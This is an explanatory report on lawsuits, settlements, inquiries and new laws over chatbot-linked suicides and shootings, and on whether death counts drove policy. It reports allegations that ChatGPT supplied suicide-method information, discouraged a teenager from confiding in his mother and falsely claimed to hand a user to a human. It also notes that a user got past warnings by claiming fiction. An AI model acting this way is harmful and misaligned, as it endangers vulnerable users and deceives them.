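Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They later also alleged that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide. The suit includes Adam's chat logs as evidence.

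Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6, 2025. Four were over deaths, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had harmed them psychologically. The dead, including Adam, were 16 to 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing him over to a human (McGuireWoods, 2025). In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut, also sued. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner.

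On February 3, 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved the coordination of 12 suits under one judge. OpenAI supported this. The Raines and the Adams estate opposed it, possibly because it would delay their cases, since the order paused every case until the court system assigned a judge.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by December 1, 2026. One of the newest suits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died that April. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If he was well beforehand, his case avoids one of the main difficulties in the others, but both claims are still allegations.

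The number of suits is a poor substitute for a death tally. Only five of the eight suits in the original request for coordination were over deaths, and only one of the three that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 was. The Connecticut case also produced at least two suits, one in state court over the killing of Adams and one in federal court over her son's suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Like the ruling in Garcia's case, this one decided only whether the suit could proceed, not whether a chatbot had caused a death.

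### What OpenAI argues in court

In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit by blaming Adam's death on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company argued that he had broken its terms of use, got around warnings by claiming to be writing about a character, and looked for information about suicide elsewhere. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

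Adam's history is relevant to causation, because a jury has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot. The misuse argument seems weaker. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene, whatever its terms of use prohibited.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the San Francisco cases, it also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families can't rely on strict product liability and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

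### What the companies changed

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a pop-up with a suicide hotline and new limits for minors | Garcia's suit, the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families, the same week |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for better safeguards | The Raines' suit, the same day |
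| September 2025 | OpenAI begins sending sensitive conversations to slower "reasoning" models and adds parental controls | The Raines' suit and a Senate hearing |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI completes a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | More suits, questions from regulators and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case |
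| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The suits of November 2025 |
| After February 2026 | OpenAI makes it more likely that staff will refer a dangerous user to the police | The mass shooting in British Columbia |

The order of events doesn't prove that each change was a response to what came before it. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) describes an August 26 post in which OpenAI promised to improve how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. Such changes take time to plan, so OpenAI had probably been working on some of them already. The New York Times also published a long account of Adam's conversations that day, so it's impossible to tell whether the lawsuit or the article influenced the timing more. Parental controls followed a month later, letting parents set hours of use and get an alert if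 the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress.

The lawsuits are less clearly the reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o, even though many of them concern that model. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, because it was launching GPT-5. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI restored the model for them within days. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. The suits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep GPT-4o, but low demand would have been enough reason to retire it.

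Character.AI was more open about outside pressure, citing recent news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors in October 2025. The ban was a much bigger concession than a hotline pop-up because it cut minors off from the company's main product. The settlements followed two months later. The companies did not disclose the terms, and settling meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

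OpenAI made the most direct admission that an old rule had been inadequate after the shooting in British Columbia. It had banned the shooter's account months earlier, but its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not call the police. After eight people died, OpenAI told Canadian lawmakers that its new protocols would have required a referral to the police, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). It also found that the shooter had opened a second account, and said it was improving its detection of people who do this.

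### Hearings, inquiries and state lawsuits

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Five days later, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley of Missouri held a hearing on harm from chatbots. Both came within three weeks of the Raines' suit, but a Reuters report in August was another likely cause. It revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Hawley opened an investigation the next day.

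At the hearing, Garcia, Matthew Raine and an unnamed Texas mother described what had happened to their children. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, presented a survey that found 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. The figure indicates how widely a faulty product could reach children, but it doesn't measure how many have been harmed.

Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its chats with Adam, six times as often as Adam did. Mathias Habib's father has made a similar count. He told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Unlike a death total, these figures describe the product's behavior. But they can mislead, because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than its users and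 may mention "suicide" several times while advising someone to call a hotline.

The FTC's inquiry could give the government data that outsiders don't have, but it does not create a public count of deaths. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. Those documents might show how many deaths the companies know about, but the agency does not have to publish the number.

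Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the October suits is deception. The states say that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and they give examples involving suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. As with the cigarette companies' *Frank Statement*, they have to compare what the company told the public with what it knew, and they don't need a total number of deaths to do that.

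Bernard and Hendrix also suggest that an August 2026 settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of social media encouraged the states to pursue OpenAI. Many of the claims against the two companies are the same, including improper collection of children's data. The chatbot deaths gave the states strong examples, but the states might have brought some of these suits anyway.

### What the new laws count

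New York passed its law on AI companions in May 2025 as part of the state budget. It requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, has similar rules and extra protections for minors. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

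Two other laws require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models, and the EU's AI Act covers those models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some systems used in hiring or medical devices.

| Rule | Start date | What companies must report | Official count of deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Nothing | No |
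| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026; reports from July 1, 2027 | Number of referrals to crisis services, and safety protocols | No |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026; state summaries from 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" | Only of deaths in a few unusual categories |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | Serious incidents, including deaths | No public total required |
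| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | Serious incidents, including deaths | No public total required |

SB 243 will produce the first official figures on chatbots and suicide, but people could easily misread them. A company will report more referrals if it gains users or gets better at recognizing distress, so an increase could be good news. The law doesn't require companies to report a denominator, such as their number of users. The totals could be very large, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but they won't show how many of those people died.

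SB 53's threshold is so high that the law would cover almost none of the deaths on the current lists. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fewer deaths count if they result from stolen or altered model files, or from a developer losing control of its model. Neither Adam Raine's death nor the shooting in British Columbia fits any of these categories.

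The EU rule comes closest to an official register. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a person's death, which could include a suicide. But the company has to learn of the death and then judge whether its model led to it. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require that judgment because it applies regardless of the cause. The EU reporting duty for high-risk systems, a group that would not include most ordinary chatbots, was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems.

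The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage minors to kill themselves. It would not set up a count of deaths. In 2026 members of Congress proposed three broader bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which focus on testing advanced models and blocking dangerous ones. None of the three was law by early December.

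### Three cases and no total

On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of state and local prosecutors, wrote to ten AI companies. The 21 signers included all five of New York City's district attorneys. They asked the companies to stop chatbots from explaining how to modify guns illegally or buy them without a background check. If a user mentions guns and seems violent or suicidal, the prosecutors want the chatbot to switch to a crisis mode that the user can't cancel by claiming to be role-playing. They also want humans to review dangerous conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams.

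The letters call chatbots' role in shootings a "growing threat", according to AsiaOne, but they give no running total and cite only three cases: Sewell Setzer's suicide, the suicide of a 23-year-old Texas man and the shooting in British Columbia. Three cases can't establish that a threat is growing. They are better evidence for the particular safeguards, since the British Columbia shooting happened after reviewers saw a warning and didn't call the police. None of the safeguards would require companies to report deaths.

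In the fall of 2026, Everytown, whose list of 74 school shootings drew heavy criticism in 2014, argued in a report that chatbots are making mass shootings worse. KPRC AM 950's *AI Report* (2026) gives the shooting at Florida State University as an example.

### Did the number of deaths matter?

The dates make it very unlikely that a death total led to the first laws. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. New York passed its law in May, when Tuovinen's recent search of the incident databases had found only two chatbot suicides. Garcia campaigned for Padilla's bill, and her son's death was the main example of what it was meant to prevent.

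A single death did not always lead to a new law. In March 2023, newspapers around the world reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The company added a crisis message, but no law like New York's followed. The man was an adult, the reports didn't give his real name, and there was no prominent lawsuit. Far fewer people also used chatbots then, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most. Still, the comparison suggests that Garcia's suit mattered beyond the news of the death itself. The suit named a company to blame, put the chat logs on the public record and gave reporters a reason to return to the story at each hearing.

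Lawsuits are clearly the main reason for the Character.AI settlements. The companies settled after a judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, which left them facing a trial. Lawsuits also help explain when OpenAI made its changes in 2025, although their effect can't be separated from that of the press coverage. By contrast, OpenAI changed its policy on police referrals after the British Columbia shooting drew public attention and a government questioned the company.

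Campaigns against social media probably sped up these responses. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia and several of the later families, had been suing technology companies since 2021. State attorneys general had spent years preparing similar claims against Meta. When the first chatbot deaths became public, some lawyers, parents and officials already knew how to use such deaths in lawsuits and campaigns.

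The number of cases may matter more from now on. OpenAI could treat one suicide as a tragedy with many causes, but 33 coordinated suits increase its potential losses at trial and let lawyers look for the same design failure in many users' chat logs. The families would still have to prove that such a failure contributed to each death.
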